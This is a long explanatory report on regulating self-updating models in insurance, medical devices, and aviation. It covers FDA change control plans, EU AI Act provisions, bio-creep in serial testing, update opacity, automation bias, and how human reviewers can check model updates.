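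The industry is probably right that detailed rules about modelling techniques would soon become outdated. The NAIC's checklist for generalized linear models already needs considerable adaptation for other kinds of model. But the UK's limit on renewal prices applies whatever technique insurers use and however often they retrain their models. A requirement to compare prices or fraud alerts between groups of customers would too.

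Self-adjustment strengthens the case for testing results, because a model that treated two groups alike in January may not do so after its February refit. Such tests can be costly, and insurers may lack the data or the legal permission to compare protected groups. A small insurer may also have too few customers for a monthly comparison to reveal much. It could test less often, but would then have good reason to let the model change less often too.

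## Can a regulator approve future changes in advance?

If the motor insurer files new factors every month, its regulators have to review twelve versions of nearly the same rating plan each year. US makers of medical devices had a similar problem, because each significant change to a device on the market needed a new application. They can now submit a predetermined change control plan instead. When a maker applies to sell a device, it lists certain future changes and the tests each one must pass, and the FDA reviews the list with the device. If the FDA agrees, the maker can release those changes later without a new application.

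In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans. Manufacturers are exempt from filing further applications only if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

### What goes into a plan

The FDA set out its detailed recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts. The example in the table adapts one of the FDA's, an imaginary hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable.

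| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and how often to expect it | Retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol | The data, the retraining method, the tests and the release procedure | False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's |
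| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Fewer false alarms might come at the cost of missed emergencies |

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining on new data of the same kind can qualify, as can adding an input such as the patient's age or making the software work with another scanner. The device must keep its intended use.

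For each change, the maker states whether a person or software will make it, and whether all devices will get the same version or each hospital will get its own. The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates, but it describes this as an evolving area and judges each device on its risks. It suggests that makers set clear boundaries on what the software can change.

The protocol has to keep the test data away from the developers. It should also compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the problem, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.

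### What still needs a new application

In one of the FDA's scenarios, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. Its sensitivity and false alarm rate haven't changed, but the maker needs a new application to advertise the prediction, because the plan contained no tests for it. In another, software that recommends ventilator settings gets an update on the approved list. But the maker has to judge which answers are right by a different standard from the one in its protocol, so this update needs a new application too.

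A third imaginary device analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its maker can add new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but it can't switch to heat-sensing cameras or offer the software directly to patients. Changing the plan itself will also generally require a new application. The August 2025 edition of the guidance includes a flowchart to help makers decide whether a change needs one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

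An approved plan has legal force, although the guidance itself isn't binding. A maker that departs from the plan would generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which can lead to seizure or a court order. An insurer that broke its own rules for the update gate would not automatically face these penalties.

### One device's update

Fibresolve is software that examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a plan for later changes. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is how much air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Version 2 combines the results of both networks, but falls back on version 1 if any of the extra information is missing.

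BaFin would treat a new risk factor in a bank's capital model as a model change. Fibresolve's maker added three inputs and a new network without submitting a new application, because it had agreed on the change with the FDA beforehand.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 cases, and version 2 detected 37. False alarms among the other 217 patients fell from 29 to 26. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and version 2 was correct for eight of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the improvement may not be real.

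The plan required Version 2 only to be non-inferior, meaning that the data had to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more in either sensitivity or specificity. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so it passed easily. It also had to meet the original study's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%.

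A ten-point margin is wide for software that catches only about 41% of cases on this test. The study that supported version 1's authorisation also used these 300 patients. Reusing them allows a clean comparison, but if the maker keeps testing new versions on the same people, it may gradually choose versions that happen to suit them. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. The researchers, who include staff of Fibresolve's maker, Imvaria, acknowledge that their study is not a new external validation.

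Fibresolve also doesn't adjust itself. People designed version 2, tested it and decided to release it, and it stays locked until they release another version. The plan saved the maker an application, but it provides little evidence about how well advance approval would work for a model that updates itself every night.

### Few devices have a plan

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,016 AI devices by the end of 2024, and that only 15 of them (about 1.5%) had a change plan. This count is early, since the FDA finalised its guidance only that December. But RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* describes later research, covering 2023 to 2025, in which most makers of AI devices still weren't using such plans, which the researchers called a "missed opportunity".

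Makers clearly want to change their products. Carvalho and colleagues report 53,315 applications to change the 1,678 devices of all kinds that the FDA had approved through its strictest route, or about 32 per device. One likely reason for the low uptake is that a maker has to predict what it will want to change before the device has been used. The approved changes may also be too narrow to justify the work. Afdideh and colleagues found that AI devices on the market are generally still locked.

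### When every update passes and the model still gets worse

A model can pass a non-inferiority test at every update and still get much worse over time if each version is compared only with the previous one. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases, and each update truly lowers that by one percentage point. A new version passes if the data rule out a loss of five points or more compared with the previous version. If the standard error of each comparison is one point, every update has about a 99% chance of passing. After ten updates, the model has probably passed every test, but it catches only 70% of cases.

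A new drug can be slightly worse than the old one, still pass, and then become the standard for the next drug. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon applied the idea to medical software in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021). They simulated rules that automatically approved or rejected a stream of proposed updates. Performance regularly declined under plausible rules that had no guaranteed limit on errors.

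Comparing each version with the original helps here, as it does with the capital model. Under that comparison, an update in the example that leaves the model four points below the original has a 26% chance of passing, and an update that leaves it five points below has a 5% chance.

But software can propose many updates. If it proposes 20 versions that are each five points worse than the original, and each is tested separately on fresh data, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The approval procedure therefore has to limit errors across the whole series of tests.

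Feng and colleagues designed two procedures that limit bad approvals. One limits their expected number over a period, and the other limits their proportion among all approvals, with a similar limit for the versions that serve as benchmarks. In both procedures, the tests share an allowance for errors. Each test uses some of it, and a successful test can restore some. Both procedures also let evidence about a proposed update accumulate over time, and they put the tests in a fixed order, so that a version must pass each test before moving to the next.

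In the simulations, these procedures controlled bad approvals without blocking many useful updates. However, the guarantees depend on the patients and the data source staying the same. Firms often update a model because its population has changed, so the guarantees are weakest for the most important updates.

The FDA's approach provides some protection against bio-creep. It requires comparisons with the original device and asks makers to assess the cumulative effect of all planned changes. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the new device must match the version from before those changes. The modified version can serve as the standard only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

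A fixed reference is useful only if the release rules apply it consistently. In one round of the sepsis experiment by Afdideh and colleagues, the retrained model caught 70.2% of cases, compared with 72.3% for the original. The rules send any version below 66% to clinicians for review. The retrained model was above that level but still went to review because the drop exceeded the permitted 1.5 points. The rules then approved the next version, even though it caught only 69.7%.

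### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act also allows some changes in advance. Before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

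Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. A life insurer that plans a monthly recalibration within stated limits could therefore avoid twelve new assessments a year.

The Act doesn't specify how precise the description has to be. "The model will improve as it sees more data" would cover almost any change, but a list of permitted values for every parameter would be impossible to write for a large neural network. Carvalho and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving unclear what counts as a substantial modification, though the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the subject.

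*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month. The provider also adds new fairness rules and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

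Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its set of requirements for proper operation, and the level at which it meets them. By this test, the hospital probably has a new system unless the provider planned the changes. The test is useful because it covers more than average accuracy, but read literally it is too strict, because an update that improved the system would also change the level at which it meets its requirements.

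Two other articles apply to self-adjusting models even when all their changes are planned. Under Article 15(4), providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs. A lender that retrains only on the borrowers it accepted would have to address that feedback loop. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them during use can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. It doesn't require a person to approve each update, so a provider could comply and still release planned recalibrations automatically.

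### Which insurance and credit models does the Act cover?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes individual risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. Motor insurance isn't on the list, so the claims predictor, the fraud detector and the renewal pricing system all fall outside these rules. If the motor insurer also scored customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments, that model would probably be high-risk.

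For these credit and insurance uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment through internal controls, without an outside body. A life insurer that builds its own pricing model would therefore both write the list of future changes and judge whether it is good enough. A supervisor could challenge that judgement later, but unlike an FDA plan, Article 43(4) doesn't give the insurer a regulator's approval in advance.

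An insurer that buys a high-risk system and makes a substantial modification to it takes on the provider's duties. A life insurer that retrains a vendor's pricing model on its own customers' data should therefore check whether the vendor planned for such retraining.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The date generally given for the listed credit and insurance uses is 2 December 2027, which was also the final deadline in the Commission's original proposal. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2028 for medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect come under them only if their design later changes significantly, so it is important to keep a record of a self-adjusting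 model's design as of that date.

### Europe's medical device reform

AI devices in Europe must comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. Afdideh and colleagues point out that no EU law yet provides a full equivalent of the FDA's plans. The AI Act accepts planned changes, but an update can still count as a significant change under the device rules and trigger a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues report that the resulting cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell devices with static models.

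In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the device rules. Legislators were still negotiating the reform in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but argue that they cover only changes a maker can anticipate. The plans would not cover a diagnostic model that keeps learning from whatever data arrive, or an AI agent that consults a constantly updated medical database.

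The proposal would also create regulatory sandboxes, where makers and regulators can test adaptive systems together for a limited time. These could provide the missing evidence about live learning, but a sandbox covers a single project and doesn't allow a product to be sold across the whole market.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, see a trade-off between the US and European systems. The US approach allows faster updates but relies on monitoring after release to catch problems, and smaller hospitals may struggle to do that monitoring. The European approach gives more assurance before release but can leave outdated models in use. They suggest a shared classification that distinguishes recalibration, retraining within a fixed model structure, and changes to the structure itself. Regulators could then approve the smaller changes in advance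 without accepting the larger ones.

### Why aviation is stricter

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. Its second concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers only models that are trained by supervised or unsupervised learning before approval and then frozen. It leaves reinforcement learning for later guidance and doesn't cover models that learn during operation. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

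EASA's 2024 paper allows unsupervised learning, even though it gives people fewer correct answers to check against, but excludes a supervised model that updates itself in flight. In these two cases, when the model learns matters more than whether its data is labelled. An aircraft maker can still retrain a model on the ground, but must then take the new version through the normal design-change process.

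This caution makes sense in aviation because a bad update could cause an accident before anyone can withdraw it, and the evidence for an aircraft's safety depends on the exact design that engineers tested. A wrong insurance price does less immediate harm, and the insurer can usually refund any overcharge. An insurer could still adopt EASA's approach by freezing the claims predictor and releasing one tested version a year, which is close to what many insurers already do.

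### Would advance approval suit insurance pricing?

The claims predictor is the best candidate among the motor insurer's models, because its formula stays the same when it recalibrates. A plan for it might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the insurer could commit to |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Recalibrate existing factors monthly and add no inputs; keep each factor within 5% of its approved value and each customer's expected cost within 10% of the approved version's |
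| Modification protocol | Use only claims that are old enough to be nearly complete; compare each update with the approved version and the last one, overall and by age group |
| Impact assessment | Show how many customers would pay more, and how much, if several factors reached their limits together |

Under this plan, the factor for young drivers could move between 1.52 and 1.68. A fall from 1.6 to 1.5, the example at the start, would be outside the limits and need a new filing. If ten of the year's twelve updates stayed within the limits, the insurer would make 20 filings a year across ten prior-approval states instead of 120. Regulators with few actuaries could spend more time on the plan and on the updates that went outside its limits.

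Flex rating, which some US states allow, is a simple form of advance approval. A change plan would add a testing protocol and an assessment of who pays more. Regulators in prior-approval states might need new powers before they could accept such a plan. An insurer would also have to agree a plan with each state separately.

In the EU, motor insurers generally don't need approval for their prices, so the plan would mainly be an internal control that a supervisor could inspect. It might be more useful for capital models, because supervisors already approve a policy for changing them. That policy could include the permitted recalibrations, the tests and a fixed baseline.

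The biggest practical difficulty is testing. Imvaria could test Fibresolve immediately on patients with known diagnoses, but an insurer has to wait for claims. With 100,000 policies and an 8% annual claim rate, the insurer gets about 667 claims a month. Chance can move that number by nearly 8% in either direction, so one month's claims can't show whether an update has made predictions 5% too low. A test on older claims would be more precise, but it might favour the old version because those claims reflect old repair costs. The insurer could check automatically that an update stays within its limits, but it would often have to wait a year for good evidence that the update was right.

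A second difficulty is that customers have conflicting interests. Suppose an update lowers the premium for 60,000 customers by €10 and raises it for the other 40,000 by €15. The insurer's income stays the same, and its predictions may be more accurate overall. A non-inferiority test on accuracy doesn't settle whether the price changes are acceptable, and an accurate update could still break the rules on unfair discrimination. The regulator would have to decide in advance how much prices could shift between groups.

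The plan would also help least in a crisis. If the price of car parts rose by 20% in a few months, the correct update would exceed the limits, and the insurer would have to file in the usual way while its prices were too low. Wider limits would avoid the delay but let larger mistakes through. It seems better to keep the limits narrow and give regulators a faster procedure for urgent increases.

The other two models are much less suitable for advance approval. For the fraud detector, the insurer could commit to a fixed number of alerts and to limits on how far alert rates may differ between groups, but it couldn't set a convincing pass mark for accuracy without many more random investigations. For the renewal pricing system, the insurer could list the permitted price changes but not say which customers would get them, since the system learns this by experimenting. Tests on past data couldn't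 show how competitors' pricing systems would respond.

A state with flex rating would be the easiest place to try a plan for the claims predictor, because the insurer could already make small changes there without prior approval. The first plan should cover only recalibration and expire after a year. Before agreeing to a new baseline, the regulator could then use a full year of claims to compare the latest version with the one it originally approved.

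## Can human reviewers keep up with a model that keeps changing?

Limits and tests agreed in advance can block many bad updates, but people still have to notice the ones that get through. That takes time, even for reviewers who never make a mistake. Suppose the motor insurer has a neural network that sorts photographs of damaged cars into repairs and write-offs and gets 2% of them wrong. Each week, the insurer retrains the network, and engineers check its results by inspecting 200 randomly chosen cars.

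If a refit raises the error rate from p₁ to p₂, the engineers need n cases from each version to detect the rise:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the engineers an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting a real rise.

| Error rate after the refit | Cases needed from each version | Time at 200 cases a week |
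|---|---|---|
| 3% | About 3,800 | 19 weeks |
| 4% | About 1,140 | 6 weeks |
| 6% | About 380 | 2 weeks |
| 10% | About 140 | Less than a week |

The engineers would notice a disaster within days. But by the time they had enough cases to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, the insurer would have refitted the network many times, and they would have seen only 200 cars from each version.

One week's inspections are weak evidence of a change in the error rate. The engineers should expect four errors at the old rate and six at the new one, but an unchanged network would still produce six or more in about one week in five. Even if the insurer already knew the old error rate precisely, it would need about 1,750 cases from the new version, or nine weeks' work. Pooling cases from several versions would reveal a lasting decline, but not which refit caused it.

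### The same car, a different answer

An engineer may also see the network write off a car that it would have approved for repair last week. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

Update opacity differs from the difficulty of explaining a neural network. Most explanation tools describe only the current version, so they might show that the network relied on damage near the wheel, but not why that damage matters more than it did last week. Hatherley gives the example of a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses from the model. A tired doctor may assume the newer diagnosis is right, though it isn't necessarily.

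One objection is that human experts change their minds too, often without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, and that a model affects far more decisions than a colleague does. This reply is convincing for neural networks but less so for simple formulas. When the claims predictor's factor for young drivers falls from 1.6 to 1.5, an actuary can see exactly why a quote changed, even if the reason for the trend in claims is unclear.

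Developers could supply explanations that compare two versions of a model, but Hatherley warns that these would only approximate the real change and might make users overconfident. Developers could also issue an "update card" with each release, listing changes in accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. These cards would be impractical for a model that changes every other day, and the extra reading could overload the people they are meant to help.

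### Announcing only the changes that matter

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose telling users about an update only when it moves the model far enough from its original behaviour. The firm first chooses a set of measurements, such as accuracy and how often the model makes each recommendation. It records them when the model goes into use and again after every update, and discloses the update if

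Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the original set of measurements, m(tᵢ) is the set after update i, and Δ is the distance between them, which can be as simple as the sum of the absolute differences. People choose the threshold ε. The rule covers updates that stay within the approved limits, since updates beyond those limits already need a new assessment.

One example is a system that helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. An update slightly improves its overall accuracy but makes it recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors would see a short notice of the change on the screen where they make the decision, while auditors would get the full record. Without the notice, a junior doctor could make a harmful decision four days after the update, unaware that the system had changed.

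Ferrario and Hatherley leave choosing thresholds and testing notices to future work, but the rule could fail for the insurer's network. Suppose the network writes off 10% of cars when it goes into use, and the threshold is two percentage points. A refit then raises the rate from 10% to 20% for electric cars, which are 5% of the total, and lowers it to 9.5% for all other cars. The overall rate is still about 10%, so the engineers get no notice. If the insurer also measures electric cars separately, the distance is about ten points and the engineers get a notice. The rule can therefore detect only changes in what the insurer measures.

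Comparing every version only with the original can also miss large changes and produce repeated notices about old ones. If the write-off rate falls to 8.1% one week and jumps to 11.9% the next, both versions are within two points of the original, so the engineers aren't told about the 3.8-point jump. If the rate then settles at 12.1%, they get a notice after every refit, even when nothing has changed since the previous refit. The insurer could catch the jump by also comparing each version with the previous one, and could avoid the repeated notices by announcing a change only if the model has changed since the last notice.

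Simply notifying reviewers that a model has changed may not help them much. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct an AI agent's moves in a simple grid game over five rounds, with an update after each round. Some participants saw only a notice of the update. Others watched the old and new versions side by side on the same board, on a random board, or on the board where the versions' scores differed most. The last comparison significantly improved participants' ability to tell whether an update had helped and made them less likely to assume that their own feedback had improved the agent.

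The insurer could similarly show its engineers the cars on which two versions of the model disagree most. The researchers, however, used known correct scores to choose the board. The insurer can find disagreements automatically, but someone still has to work out which version is right.

### When a better model leads to worse decisions

People who work with a model learn where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with online workers who judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but earned nothing if they did. The AI was right 80% of the time, so workers who accepted all its advice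 would earn nothing on average. To make money, they had to learn where it failed, for example on blue squares.

After 75 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a version that made no new kinds of mistake, so it might now fail only on small blue squares. They did better than they would have without the update. Other workers got a version that failed on objects the old one had got right, and they did worse than they would have without the update.

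A worker who knew all the old version's weak spots would earn 3.2 cents per object on average. If all the new version's mistakes fell on objects on which the worker used to trust the model, and the worker didn't adapt, that average would fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. Workers' results recovered as they learned the new weak spots, but an engineer whose model changes every week might never have time to catch up.

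Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression to predict credit risk from 200 examples, then trained another from 5,000. The second model ranked borrowers better, with an AUC of 0.77 rather than 0.72, but its compatibility with the first was only 0.66, meaning it misclassified about a third of the cases that the first had got right. A routine recalibration would probably change much less, because its training data wouldn't grow 25-fold.

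To address this, the researchers added an extra penalty during training for mistakes on cases the old version had got right. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a high one could make the model noticeably worse. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) improved this trade-off by tailoring updates to individual users, although the improvement varied widely. In a regulated firm, tailored updates would multiply the versions to validate, and two engineers could get different answers about the same car.

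Experts may be less sensitive to a model's changes than online workers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (Lee, Alvero et al., 2026) reports a randomised field experiment in college admissions, in which arbitrary variation in an algorithm's predictions had little effect on experts' decisions. The workers in the earlier experiment couldn't become experts, because the correct labels were random. Updates therefore probably most disrupt the work of people who have little besides the model to rely on, such as pricing managers.

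### Why reviewers miss mistakes

The sample-size calculation assumed that engineers catch every error they see. But people tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

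Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to use recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

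In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a mistake because of good advice. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

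*Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an earlier mammography experiment that found a much larger effect. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A model that performs well for months before a bad refit could mislead its reviewers similarly.

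Automation bias can also keep a decline in the network's accuracy out of the firm's own statistics. If the engineers catch 60% of the network's errors, an error rate of 2% shows up as 1.2%, and a rise to 3% shows up as 1.8%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 6,400 cases per version, or 32 weeks. If the engineers also come to trust the network more and catch only 40% of its errors, the recorded rate after the rise is 3% × 0.4 = 1.2%, the same as before. The insurer would have to plant known errors among the cases to find out that its engineers were missing more.

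In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse results from the person and the AI together. In a field experiment testing this idea with 181 recruiters, those with a better AI judged applications less accurately than those with a worse one.

### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human review can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found little evidence that people could do what the policies required. People often follow an algorithm's wrong advice and reject its good advice, and their overrides can introduce new biases. Firms and agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can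 be harder than making the predictions themselves.

According to Green, this leads to a second problem. Having a reviewer reassures the public and lawmakers, so an agency can introduce a system that would otherwise be too unreliable to use. When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

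Model updates strengthen this argument. An engineer who approves a bad write-off four days after a refit may get the blame for a change that nobody announced. A legal duty to let people disregard or stop a system doesn't ensure that they can tell when to do so.

The main reply to Green is that review can work if reviewers have proper training, authority, time and tools. Some of the evidence of failure comes from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. But the physicians in Pakistan were also doing familiar work, and their training didn't protect them from this bias. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small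 study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

Lending provides better evidence for the reply. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which loan officers could overrule an algorithm that was usually right. The officers improved results by correcting a small number of its mistakes. When they could see the factors behind a recommendation, they chose better cases to overrule, particularly those where the factors seemed to contradict each other, though they didn't disagree much more often. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, so the authority to overrule helps only if reviewers use it selectively.

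Reviewers also need time. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more to profits when they gathered information that was hard to quantify, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. Insurers may have fewer people for such work. TechSpot reports that automation handles about 55% of claims at the US insurer Lemonade, and that employment of US claims adjusters fell by 21% in the year to May 2026. These figures don't show how long the remaining adjusters spend on each claim, but they give no sign that insurers are hiring more people to check their models.

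Better tools can help reviewers, but explanations of a model's decisions are unreliable aids. In an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, largely when it was wrong, and didn't make their decisions more accurate. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested explanations of credit decisions on consumers in *Credit where credit is due* and found that how the explanations affected consumers' ability to spot errors depended on the type of error.

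Warnings about particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

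The recommendations in this trial didn't change while the physicians worked. If a model refits every week, the general accuracy figure would soon be out of date, and the insurer would have to check that the traffic light still picked out the right cases. Green's critique is therefore strongest against a rule that requires a human reviewer and nothing more. The replies support review under conditions that a firm has tested, and the firm may need to test them again after a large update.

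### Reviewing updates and limits instead

Green would shift the burden from front-line staff to institutions. An agency would have to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. It would then have to get public approval and keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm. A private insurer wouldn't normally seek public approval for its models, but it could also move much of its reviewers' effort from checking single decisions to checking the model's updates and limits.

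This would let the engineers use their 200 weekly inspections much more efficiently. Before each release, software could run the old and new networks on the same photographs, and the engineers could inspect only the cars on which the networks disagree. Suppose the new network is wrong and the old one right on 2% of cars, and the reverse is true on 1%. The error rate has risen by one percentage point, the same rise that took 19 weeks to detect. With the same power and false alarm rate, the engineers would need to inspect only about 70 cars, which the software would select from about 2,300 photographs.

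The old version is wrong about 2% of cars and the new version about 3%. Even if they were never wrong about the same car, about 190 inspections would be enough. The engineers could finish within a week, before the new version affected any customer. They shouldn't know which version gave which answer, since they might favour the newer one.

| What people review | What they can catch | What they can miss |
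|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | Facts about a customer that the model lacks | A small rise in errors across thousands of cases |
| Updates | New mistakes, and the customers they affect | Mistakes that both versions make |
| Limits | Results outside a set range, whatever caused them | Bad decisions within the range |

The insurer would still need some random inspections to find mistakes that both versions make. This kind of comparison also works only when someone can quickly find the right answer, which isn't possible for the claims predictor. Until the claims come in, limits on price changes protect the insurer's customers better than having a person review each quote.

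People who review updates can become complacent too. If one monthly update in 50 is harmful, an actuary will see a bad one about every four years, after approving dozens of good ones. A report that every test has passed is also automated advice, and Green mentions evidence that people work better with algorithms when they make a preliminary judgement before seeing the recommendation. Before opening the results, the actuary could write down which customers she expects to pay more. The insurer could also occasionally give her a deliberately faulty update, with safeguards to keep it out of use, and see whether she rejects it.

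Even when updates are reviewed, the engineers still have to learn each new version's weak spots. The insurer could keep refitting the network every week but release a new version only once a month, so the engineers would have one set of changes to learn instead of four. Some improvements would reach customers up to three weeks later, which seems acceptable unless repair costs or car designs are changing unusually fast.
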